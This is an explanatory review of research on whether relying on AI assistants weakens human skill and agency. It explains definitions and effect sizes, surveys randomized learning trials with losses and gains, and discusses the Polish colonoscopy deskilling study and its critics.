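# Does handing tasks to AI reduce human capability, and how can human agency be measured?

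## What do capability, agency and share of work mean?

People now give artificial intelligence (AI) systems a large part of the writing, programming, analysis and advice-seeking that they used to do alone or with other people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) estimates that coursework makes up roughly one in eight conversations on one major AI assistant. This raises a question about skill, which is whether people who hand thinking to a machine become worse at thinking without it, and whether that is inevitable. It also raises a question about control, which is how much of the result still depends on the person if the machine does most of the work. Education researchers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on these questions, often using the same words in different senses.

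### Two analysts

Suppose two analysts at a firm use the same AI system to write separate reports on whether the firm should open an office in Lisbon. Analyst A lets the AI write 95% of the text, but he sets the question, checks the evidence behind the draft, discovers that the rent figures are years out of date, and changes the conclusion from yes to no. Analyst B writes 60% of her report herself. The AI supplies the rest, including the conclusion, which she adopts without examining.

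The share of work is the proportion of a task, counted in steps, time, words or code, that the machine performs. Counted in words, it is 95% for Analyst A and 40% for Analyst B. Counted in hours the ranking could flip, since the AI drafts in minutes and the checking may take Analyst A two days. (Some researchers prefer to rate human involvement directly, as on the five-level Human Agency Scale.)

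Assisted performance is how well or how quickly a person does a task while using the AI. If the AI's conclusion is right, Analyst B's report may be as good as her colleague's, and she may finish sooner.

Unaided capability is what a person can do in a given domain without the AI, including after a delay and on new problems. Readers can't judge it from either report. Analyst A may be a veteran who could have drafted the whole report himself, or he may have forgotten how, and only a test without the AI would measure this. Unaided capability is narrower than combined capability, which is what a person can achieve with the tools, rights and help available.

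Agency is the extent to which what happens depends on a person's own goals and judgement. If Analyst A had read the evidence differently, the firm would have received different advice, but nothing Analyst B thinks about Lisbon affects her conclusion. Analyst A therefore has more agency, even though the machine did a larger share of the work in A's case, so ranking the two analysts by share of work would put them in the wrong order for agency.

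Agency and unaided capability can also vary independently. Fan points out that a learner can keep full authority over decisions while delegating the thinking, and that a system can make every choice for the learner but leave the learner to do all the thinking. For example, a pupil using a drill program that picks every exercise may still become very good at fractions.

### Rival definitions of agency

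That is one of several definitions of agency. In the standard philosophical conception, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the main alternatives. Some philosophers locate agency in the power to initiate an action, even spontaneously and for no reason. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their motives and want to be moved by some of them rather than others. Accounts of "minimal agency" also count as agents simple creatures that may have no mental representations.

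These definitions work well for their own purposes but do little to distinguish the two analysts. Analyst B acts intentionally when she pastes in the AI's conclusion. She has a reason (the deadline), she initiates the action, and on reflection she may wholeheartedly endorse her desire to get home on time.

Research on human–computer interaction addresses the difficulty more directly, but it also uses its terms inconsistently. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of the field and found that only 58 explicitly defined either term. Most of the papers (122) discussed agency as execution, meaning direct involvement in carrying out a task, and 99 discussed it as decision. Another 41 considered whether outcomes fit the user's values and goals, regardless of the user's part in producing them, and 24 considered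 how technology shapes those values. Many papers fell into more than one category. Analyst A decides a great deal and executes little, while Analyst B does the reverse, so two researchers could study the same pair and reach opposite conclusions about who has more agency.

The review also separates material control from the feeling of control. In two of the papers, researchers used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles before the people could respond to an event themselves. Delaying the stimulation slightly, but still moving the muscles before the person could, strengthened the person's sense of having acted. People may therefore report feeling in control of an action they did not cause.

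Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that a canonical definition of agency is worth seeking. They propose a profile of several capacities, among them pursuing goals, making decisions, planning, learning and operating without outside control. Their main subject is artificial agents, but a profile also suits people, who can be strong in one capacity and weak in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "autonomy" only for the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Even when an AI system runs unattended for hours, its user may still reject the result.

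The working definition, dependence on a person's own goals and judgement, includes decision and fit with one's values from this collection but leaves out execution and felt control. Leaving out execution is a drawback, because several papers in the review by Bennett and colleagues suggest that deciding without executing diminishes agency. People in supported living, for instance, kept more of their sense of self by doing things with their own hands, and other papers linked the loss of execution to a loss of flexibility. Analyst A may likewise find that his judgement about drafts gets worse once he stops writing any. Under the working definition, giving up the writing would then be a cause of lost agency, to be looked for in evidence, and not a loss by definition.

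### Performance, learning and who does the thinking

Success during practice is a poor guide to unaided capability. Psychologists distinguished the two long before generative AI. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "performance" to mean what can be observed while someone is acquiring a skill or just afterwards, and "learning" to mean the relatively permanent change that helps them retain the skill and apply it in new situations.

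Their review shows that learning can occur without improving performance, and that better performance during practice can accompany less learning. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, one group of rats received no food for reaching the end of a maze until day 11, and until then made as many errors as rats that never got any. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had received food throughout, which showed that they had been learning the maze before their performance improved. In a 2007 study by Rohrer and Taylor, people practised calculating the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next solved more of them during practice, but those who worked through the problems in mixed order did better a week later.

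Neither experiment involved AI, so they show only that good practice scores can go with poor learning. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental research and policy organisation, reports in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that in several studies students with general-purpose chatbots produce better work than their peers, but that this advantage disappears or reverses in exams without the chatbot. Gains tend to last longer with tools designed or used for teaching.

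Fan offers a framework that separates the relevant quantities. It starts with the assistance offered, which can range from finished answers through hints and feedback to an evaluation of the person's own attempt. How the person uses that assistance determines the allocation of cognitive work, meaning who plans, generates, monitors, verifies and corrects. Next comes the immediate output, such as an essay or a piece of code. The last quantity is unaided capability, which researchers have to measure before and after a period of use. Here is the framework applied to the analysts.

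| Quantity | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance offered | Full drafts on request | Full drafts on request |
| Allocation of cognitive work | He plans, verifies and corrects; the AI generates nearly all the text | She generates most of the text; the AI supplies the conclusion and nobody verifies it |
| Immediate output | A report advising against Lisbon | A report advising for Lisbon |
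| Unaided capability, before and after | Unknown without a test | Unknown without a test |

The same assistance can go with different allocations of thinking between the person and the AI. Fan separates the two because a person can click passively through a hint system until the answer appears, or can take a finished answer apart and check it. The allocation matters because people often learn through the effortful parts of practice, such as retrieving a fact or finding their own mistakes, so an assistant that removes the effort may also remove the learning. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Of the trials that Fan reviews, three randomly assigned the kind of assistance, but none randomly assigned the allocation, so people who kept more of the thinking may simply have been stronger or more motivated learners.

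Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call what Analyst B does with the conclusion "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's judgement as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task requires. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants on reasoning puzzles, and secretly controlled whether an optional chatbot answered correctly. In the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and fell 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. Confidence rose with chatbot use, even after errors. These results are consistent with surrender, but a person who checks a wrong answer and misses the fault would produce much the same results as one who never checks.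 *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics learners, uses the contrast between offloading and surrender to explain why calculators and chatbots might differ, since a chatbot can also take over the reasoning that a calculator leaves to the student.

Fan also distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still learning one. The same person can be in either group, depending on the domain and the time. An experienced programmer who picks up an unfamiliar code library is a learner again for that library, and a student may be an expert in something outside the curriculum. An existing skill can decay through lack of practice, which is deskilling, while a skill still being learned may never develop.

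### Two baselines for a loss

"AI reduces capability" can therefore mean two things, and the same result can make one true and the other false. Suppose a learner scores 50 on an unaided test, studies with AI for a term, and then scores 60 on an equivalent unaided test. Suppose also that the same learner would have scored 70 after studying without AI.

Change from the starting point: 60 − 50 = +10

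Difference from learning without AI: 60 − 70 = −10

The learner has gained 10 points by the first sum and lost 10 by the second. Two people can therefore agree about every number but describe the result differently. Someone who says AI helped the learner improve may be describing the first sum, and someone who says AI held the learner back is describing the second.

Nobody can observe the 70 directly, because the learner used AI during the term. Researchers estimate it from a control group, preferably by assigning people to the groups at random. Before-and-after scores alone can mislead in either direction. An ageing professional who slips from 80 to 75 while using AI has lost 5 points, but AI caused none of that loss if the score would have fallen to 75 anyway. With learners, the more common danger is that their scores rise, which hides the fact that they would have risen further without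 AI. Trials with a control group mostly report the comparison with learning without AI, so pupils who "lost" skill according to a headline about such a trial may know more than they did at the start.

### Reading the size of a difference

Ten points on one test may be trivial and on another enormous. Researchers therefore often express differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Cohen's *d* is the usual form for two groups. As *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, defines it:

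*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled SD

The pooled SD combines the spread within the two groups, giving more weight to the larger group. If the group with AI averages 60, the group without it averages 70, and the pooled SD is 20, the difference is half a standard deviation, so the size of *d* is 0.5. With a pooled SD of 5, the same ten-point difference would make it 2.

One can also turn *d* into a probability. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with equal spread, *d* = 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Two trials in Fan's review found effects in opposite directions. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new library with AI did worse on a later quiz (*d* = 0.738), so an engineer who learned without AI would outscore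 one who learned with it about 70% of the time. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised students' unaided test scores by 0.27 SD, so a student with access would outscore one without it about 58% of the time. In both trials the groups overlap heavily, and many people in the lower-scoring group did better than many in the higher-scoring one.

Textbooks often label an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Jacob Cohen, who proposed these labels, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicide with an effect of only 0.1, which would still be important. Percentages can also mislead. Shen and Tamkin's engineers and the school pupils in a mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues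 both scored 17% lower than their control groups, but this does not show that the harm was equal, because the tests and the spread of scores differ.

### What "necessarily" requires

One sound counterexample refutes the claim that delegating cognitive work necessarily weakens the person who delegates. It must involve real delegation and a test of unaided capability, preferably after a delay and on new problems, and it must use the same baseline as the claim. The learner who went from 50 to 60 refutes the claim that people who use AI always end up below where they started, but does not refute the claim that they always end up below where they would have been without it.

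The trial by Contractor and Reyes looks like a counterexample to the claim on the more demanding baseline. Students with access to the assistant outscored the control group, and most of the gain remained a week later. If access had harmed every student, the group with access would not have scored higher on average, except by chance. But the gains were concentrated among students who asked the assistant to explain concepts, and those who had it generate text lost their gains once it was gone. A defender of the claim could reply that the students who asked for explanations may never have delegated the thinking that mattered.

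That reply has some force, but it narrows the claim to delegating the parts of the thinking that build or maintain the skill. If its defender identifies those parts by looking at who lost skill, the claim becomes true by definition and no experiment could test it. The defender therefore has to say in advance which parts those are.

A single case of delegation without loss would not show how common loss is, which depends on how people use these systems over months and years. Fan concludes that the evidence supports no claim about the population in either direction. The trials that measure unaided capability are small and tied to particular settings, and the records of millions of conversations with general-purpose assistants do not show what the users can do alone.

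## Do learners perform worse once the AI is taken away?

Researchers can test this by giving a random half of their participants an AI assistant for a period of study or practice, then taking it away and giving everyone the same test. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in ability and motivation, so a gap in test scores that is too big to be luck must come from the assistant. By the end of 2026, at least twenty teams had run experiments of this general kind on students and other novices. Their results range from a clear loss to a clear gain.

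Nearly all of them use the stricter of the two baselines, so a "loss" here usually means people learned less than they would have without AI.

### Trials that found a loss

In a trial published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 839 high-school pupils in Turkey to practise mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, or with no AI. According to Fan, pupils with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it, while pupils with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the exam differences to −0.19 standard deviations for plain GPT-4 and −0.01 for the tutor. On a hundred-point exam, pupils who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored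 about five points lower than the control group.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant (GPT-4o) that could write the full solution on request. They took a quiz without AI straight afterwards. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The loss in Turkey was also reported as 17%, but the effect size here was 0.738 standard deviations, almost four times as large. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

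The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may explain their lead. But the quiz contained no code-writing questions and came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure whether the gap would last or how it would affect real programming. The trial also didn't test whether AI erodes existing skills, because none of the participants knew the library beforehand. Shen and Tamkin suspect that AI agents and autocomplete would do more harm than a chatbot, since composing a question for a chatbot takes some thought.

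Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic in AI with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later, the longest gap between use and test of any trial discussed here. The ChatGPT users averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*. The trial covered only one assignment, though, and the students with ChatGPT may have spent less time on it, which would explain part of the difference.

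*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In Experiment 1, the AI group worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem. Wrong answers weren't penalized and pay didn't depend on results, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The effect size for problems solved was −0.45.

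That figure is probably too large because of how the researchers selected people for the analysis. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This rule removed the weakest people from the control group, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, it removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept most of its weakest members while the control group lost them, which would produce a gap even if the AI had no effect.

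Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in Experiment 2. They gave 667 new participants three easy problems before any AI appeared, and excluded people based only on those problems and an attention check. This time they excluded about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%, an effect of −0.20. The gap is still statistically significant, but it amounts to about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.24).

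The better of the two fraction experiments therefore supports the title's claim about performance but does not establish its claim about persistence. Experiment 3, on reading comprehension, supports both. After five questions with AI, participants answered 76% of three further questions correctly, against 89% in the control group (*d* = −0.42), and skipped 8% against 1%. In this experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. All three tests came immediately after the AI was removed. Some participants may have been annoyed or thrown by losing it, and losing a list of worked solutions to easy problems is a very different experience from losing GPT-5.

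The weakest evidence of loss comes from logic puzzles. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 adults to put six objects in order from five logical constraints. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then alone again. The "AI" was simulated and always right. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

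All three groups improved. They were equally accurate in the last phase, but the group that had the cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had none. It also improved less in correct objects per minute (1.32 against 1.95), though that difference passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, *p* < 0.10). Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that people who requested help did worse afterwards than people who didn't. But people who find the puzzles hard are more likely both to ask for help and to do badly later, whether or not the help harms them.

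### Trials that found a gain

Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They allowed AI in randomly chosen sessions and banned it in the rest, with proctors watching. On a five-question test taken without help immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56% (0.28 SD). On a surprise ten-question test a week later, the AI group scored 3.9 points above the control group's 50% (0.21 SD).

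A week later, about half of the gain remained when measured in percentage points and about three-quarters when measured in standard deviations, because scores on the later, longer test were less spread out. The later gain is also less certain (*p* = 0.068). However, students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the later result doesn't have this problem. Students also wrote essays without AI that day, and graders rated the AI group's 0.24 SD higher (*p* = 0.083).

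Students had ordinary ChatGPT rather than a specially built tutor, and they could use it as they liked, including to write the essay. So giving learners a plain chatbot can't by itself explain the losses in Turkey.

Study time may be part of the explanation. Most of the Middlebury students used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, students who finish early can leave, so Contractor and Reyes say their result does not imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the loss in exam scores fell mainly on the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored the same as them. Fan describes similar evidence from 3.2 million interactions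 on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Both findings are what one would expect if students used AI to study less, though neither comes from an experiment on study time.

In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), Kumar and colleagues used AI as a coach. Participants practised responding with empathy in personal and workplace conversations. They wrote their own replies, and the AI then suggested improvements, such as acknowledging the other person's feelings or holding back unsolicited advice. In a later conversation, the coached participants used more of these strategies. Fan reports that the trial had 968 participants and found an improvement of 0.98 SD on most of the dimensions measured.

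That is a very large effect, but it may overstate how much participants improved, because the coach's feedback concentrated on the same dimensions that the researchers scored. Participants may have learned to meet the coach's standard without becoming much better at supporting a friend in trouble. Still, they learned something from an AI that they could then use on their own. They had kept the part of the work they were trying to learn, so this is more a case of learning with AI than of delegating to it.

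### Tutors in ordinary classrooms

Trials in schools and universities last longer and give a better idea of what happens when AI becomes part of a course. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to continue as usual or to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of each week's lessons. Contractor and Reyes analysed results for 1,423 pupils and report that, after eight weeks, those in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI.

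A longer trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found a much smaller effect over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo beside the exercises to give hints and questions but no answers. Pupils in the control group had their usual remedial sessions, often with other practice software. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

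The AI tutor may have contributed nothing, because pupils hardly used it. The median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Pupils typically used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the obstacle was engagement, not access. This low use makes the two years of data much less informative than they sound about whether AI weakens learners. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built the AI into exercises that pupils had to master before moving on. They found only marginally significant gains on a delayed test, mainly on material the pupils had practised.

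*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which instructors decided what AI tools to build. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and technology, at universities in the United States and elsewhere. The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce their tools at once and which would wait a term. The tools included coaches that asked guiding questions, tutors for exam practice, and role-plays with simulated business clients. On exams without AI, scores rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis by student and 0.26 SD in the analysis by class.

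This is the strongest evidence so far that university students can learn more with AI over a whole term, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the larger one runs from 0.06 to 0.59. The redesign itself may also explain some of the gain, because an instructor who reworks a course with technical help from a research team may teach it better even if the AI adds little. Li and colleagues had too few classes of each design to tell which designs worked. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI would give an answer.

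The classroom trials' estimates of the benefit range from almost nothing to about a third of a standard deviation, and none of the three large trials found a loss.

### What researchers assigned and what people chose

A popular explanation for the mixed results is that AI harms people who ask it for answers but not those who ask for hints. The usual evidence is Experiment 2 by Liu and colleagues, who asked the AI group at the end how they had used the assistant. These are the results on the final three problems.

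| Group | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use the AI | 12% | 89% |
| Control group | – | 77% |

People who asked for answers did worst. Their scores fell by 11 points from the opening test, while the scores of people who asked for hints rose by 5. These results don't justify advising everyone to ask for hints, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who had the AI but ignored it scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though the two groups had almost the same experience. The AI can't have caused that difference. The people who ignored it were presumably better at fractions to begin with, or keener, and similar differences may separate the people who wanted hints from the people who wanted answers. The groups did not differ significantly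 on the opening test, but three easy problems can't reveal small differences in ability. Liu and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

The same caution applies to other trials, where the groups are often tiny. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted their AI users into six patterns of use. The four programmers who delegated all the code to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood did best, at 86%. In the Middlebury trial, about six students, or 9% of AI users, had ChatGPT do the work for them. Their essays scored 1.5 SD above the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's.

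For causal evidence, researchers have to assign the kind of help at random. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards a more active use of the same AI tool. In four of them the steering raised later test scores:

- The hint-giving version of GPT-4 in Turkey beat the plain version by 0.18 SD.
- Written guidance on how to use the AI added 0.22 SD in a trial by Gallegos.
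- A structured sequence of prompts added 0.78 SD in a trial by Hou and colleagues, in which 95 undergraduates who had never taken a construction course studied construction engineering.
- A requirement to take notes added 0.13 to 0.14 SD in a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues.

The other two attempts failed. Students learned no more from a specially designed programming tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. Written guidance led students learning Esperanto to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam scores.

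There is causal evidence that the form of the help can change how much people learn. The evidence is weaker for the usual explanation, that learners benefit because they do more of the effortful thinking themselves, since researchers assigned the prompts, instructions and note-taking but learners still decided how hard to think. Changing what students do with a chatbot also doesn't always help them learn, as the Esperanto trial found.

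### The results side by side

The table gives the number of people in the final analysis where it differs from the number recruited. A minus sign means people who had used AI did worse than the comparison group.

| Trial | Participants | Period with AI | Test without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 839 pupils in all groups | Mathematics practice | Exam after the practice period | −0.19 SD |
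| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | The same 839 | Mathematics practice | The same exam | −0.01 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | −0.74 SD |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates | One assignment | After 45 days | −1.1 points out of 10 |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 305 adults | 12 fraction problems | Immediately | −0.45 SD, inflated by selection |
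| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 585 adults | 11 fraction problems | Immediately | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 168 adults | 5 reading questions | Immediately | −0.42 SD |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 adults | 20 minutes of puzzles | After a short break | Equal accuracy, slower after cheap help |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately; after a week | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
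| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people | Two rounds of coaching | A later conversation | +0.98 SD on most dimensions |
| LearnLM team, Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils | 8 weeks | At the end | +0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | 18 schools | 2 school years | Regular district tests | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students in 55 classes | Whole terms | Course exams | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

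The thirteen rows measure different things, so an average of the last column would mean very little. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered a software library that people had first encountered half an hour earlier, whereas the Tennessee tests covered a year of school mathematics, on which almost any programme has a small effect.

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average for a narrower set of 14 earlier trials, all of which used students, had a control group without AI and tested everyone unaided. The mean effect is +0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This average summarizes those 14 trials fairly, but it is a poor guide to AI and learning in general because the set includes only students. That excludes the programmers, online fraction-solvers and puzzle-solvers, who account for most of the losses in the table. The set also omits Barcaui's trial.

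Published trials may also overstate the benefits of AI. Fan cites an analysis of AI in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published. In another review that Fan cites, only 21% of 56 studies met minimum requirements for statistical power. Small published trials tend to exaggerate effects in whichever direction their authors find interesting, so Shen and Tamkin's −0.74 could be exaggerated just as the larger gains could.

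### Brain activity and essay writing

An often-cited study from the MIT Media Lab measured brain activity rather than skill. Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record 54 people as they wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions in frequency bands associated with focused attention, and they had trouble recalling what they had written. When some of them later wrote without help, their connectivity remained low, an effect the researchers called "cognitive debt".

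*Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission that borrows the phrase and shares the worry, nonetheless warns that the sample was small and that there may be selection effects. The study had 54 people across three conditions, or about 18 in each. A more basic problem is that a person who lets ChatGPT write the essay is doing less, so weaker brain activity during the writing is expected and isn't evidence of lost ability. The later session without ChatGPT is more relevant, but connectivity doesn't measure how well someone writes. The study gives a reason to test people's unaided writing after months of AI use, but it can't replace that test.

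### Must learners lose?

Using AI does not necessarily leave learners less capable than they would have been without it. The Sierra Leone and 19-university trials show this over weeks and months, and the Middlebury trial provides weaker evidence of the same with a plain chatbot.

The reply that successful learners never really delegated fits the empathy trial and most of the university courses. It is harder to apply to a trial in Contractor and Reyes's review, in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Beginners who could have OpenAI's Codex write code for them were 1.67 SD ahead during training. On a test without Codex they were level with the others (−0.05 SD), and a week later they were, if anything, ahead. Bassner and colleagues found much the same at the Technical University of Munich, where students with unrestricted ChatGPT did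 better on a programming exercise and learned as much as students without AI (−0.01 SD).

These trials come closest to showing delegation without loss, but they aren't conclusive, because both were small enough to miss a loss the size of the one in Turkey. No trial has yet randomly assigned learners to hand over all of the thinking and found that they learned just as much, and such a result would be surprising. The evidence is therefore still consistent with a narrower claim, that learners who let the AI do all the thinking in a task learn less from that task. The trials with ready-made answers give this claim some support.

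The evidence does not show that AI is harmless to learners either. Properly randomized comparisons found losses with the plain chatbot in Turkey and in the corrected fraction experiment. These losses were modest, but three of the five teams that reported losses gave people AI for 35 minutes or less. The longest trial, in Tennessee, used a tutor that would not give answers and that pupils mostly ignored. No experiment has yet followed learners through years of getting answers from AI on request.

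## Do professionals lose skills they already have?

Most of those trials, including Shen and Tamkin's, tested people on something they had just begun to learn, so the results can't show whether using AI weakens a skill that someone has practiced for twenty years.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling" (never developing a skill) and "mis-skilling" (learning a flawed skill that passes for a real one).

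Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence and different remedies. To show that a professional has lost a skill, researchers need a record of what that person could do before using AI. To show that a novice never built the skill, they need a comparison with people who learned without AI. A professional whose skill has lapsed may need only regular practice with the AI switched off, but someone who never built the skill has to be taught it. A hospital could keep its senior doctors in practice and still run short of skilled doctors once they retire, if its junior doctors never learned the same skills.

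### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, looks for growths and removes them. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer, so the rate is a standard measure of their performance.

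*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares detection rates at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a larger trial, so the system automatically ran on some days and not on others. For their main comparison, Budzyń and colleagues used only colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

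The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

| Procedures without AI | Before AI (795) | After AI (648) |
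|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would be bad for patients, but it isn't quite the same as losing a skill. A doctor who looks less carefully without AI may still be able to find just as many adenomas when trying. Three months is also a short time to forget something practised for 28 years.

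### What the critics said

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarize the published objections. One is that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Including procedures done with AI, they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients were slightly younger, and the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. More of the new patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they only split age into under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in.

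The study's supplementary analysis strengthens this objection. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had earlier achieved without it. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, their results with AI should not have fallen. Lower rates both with and without AI suggest that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that everyone was rushed. The evidence for a fall with AI is weaker, though, because the adjusted difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that earlier randomized trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials had also become less careful when working without it.

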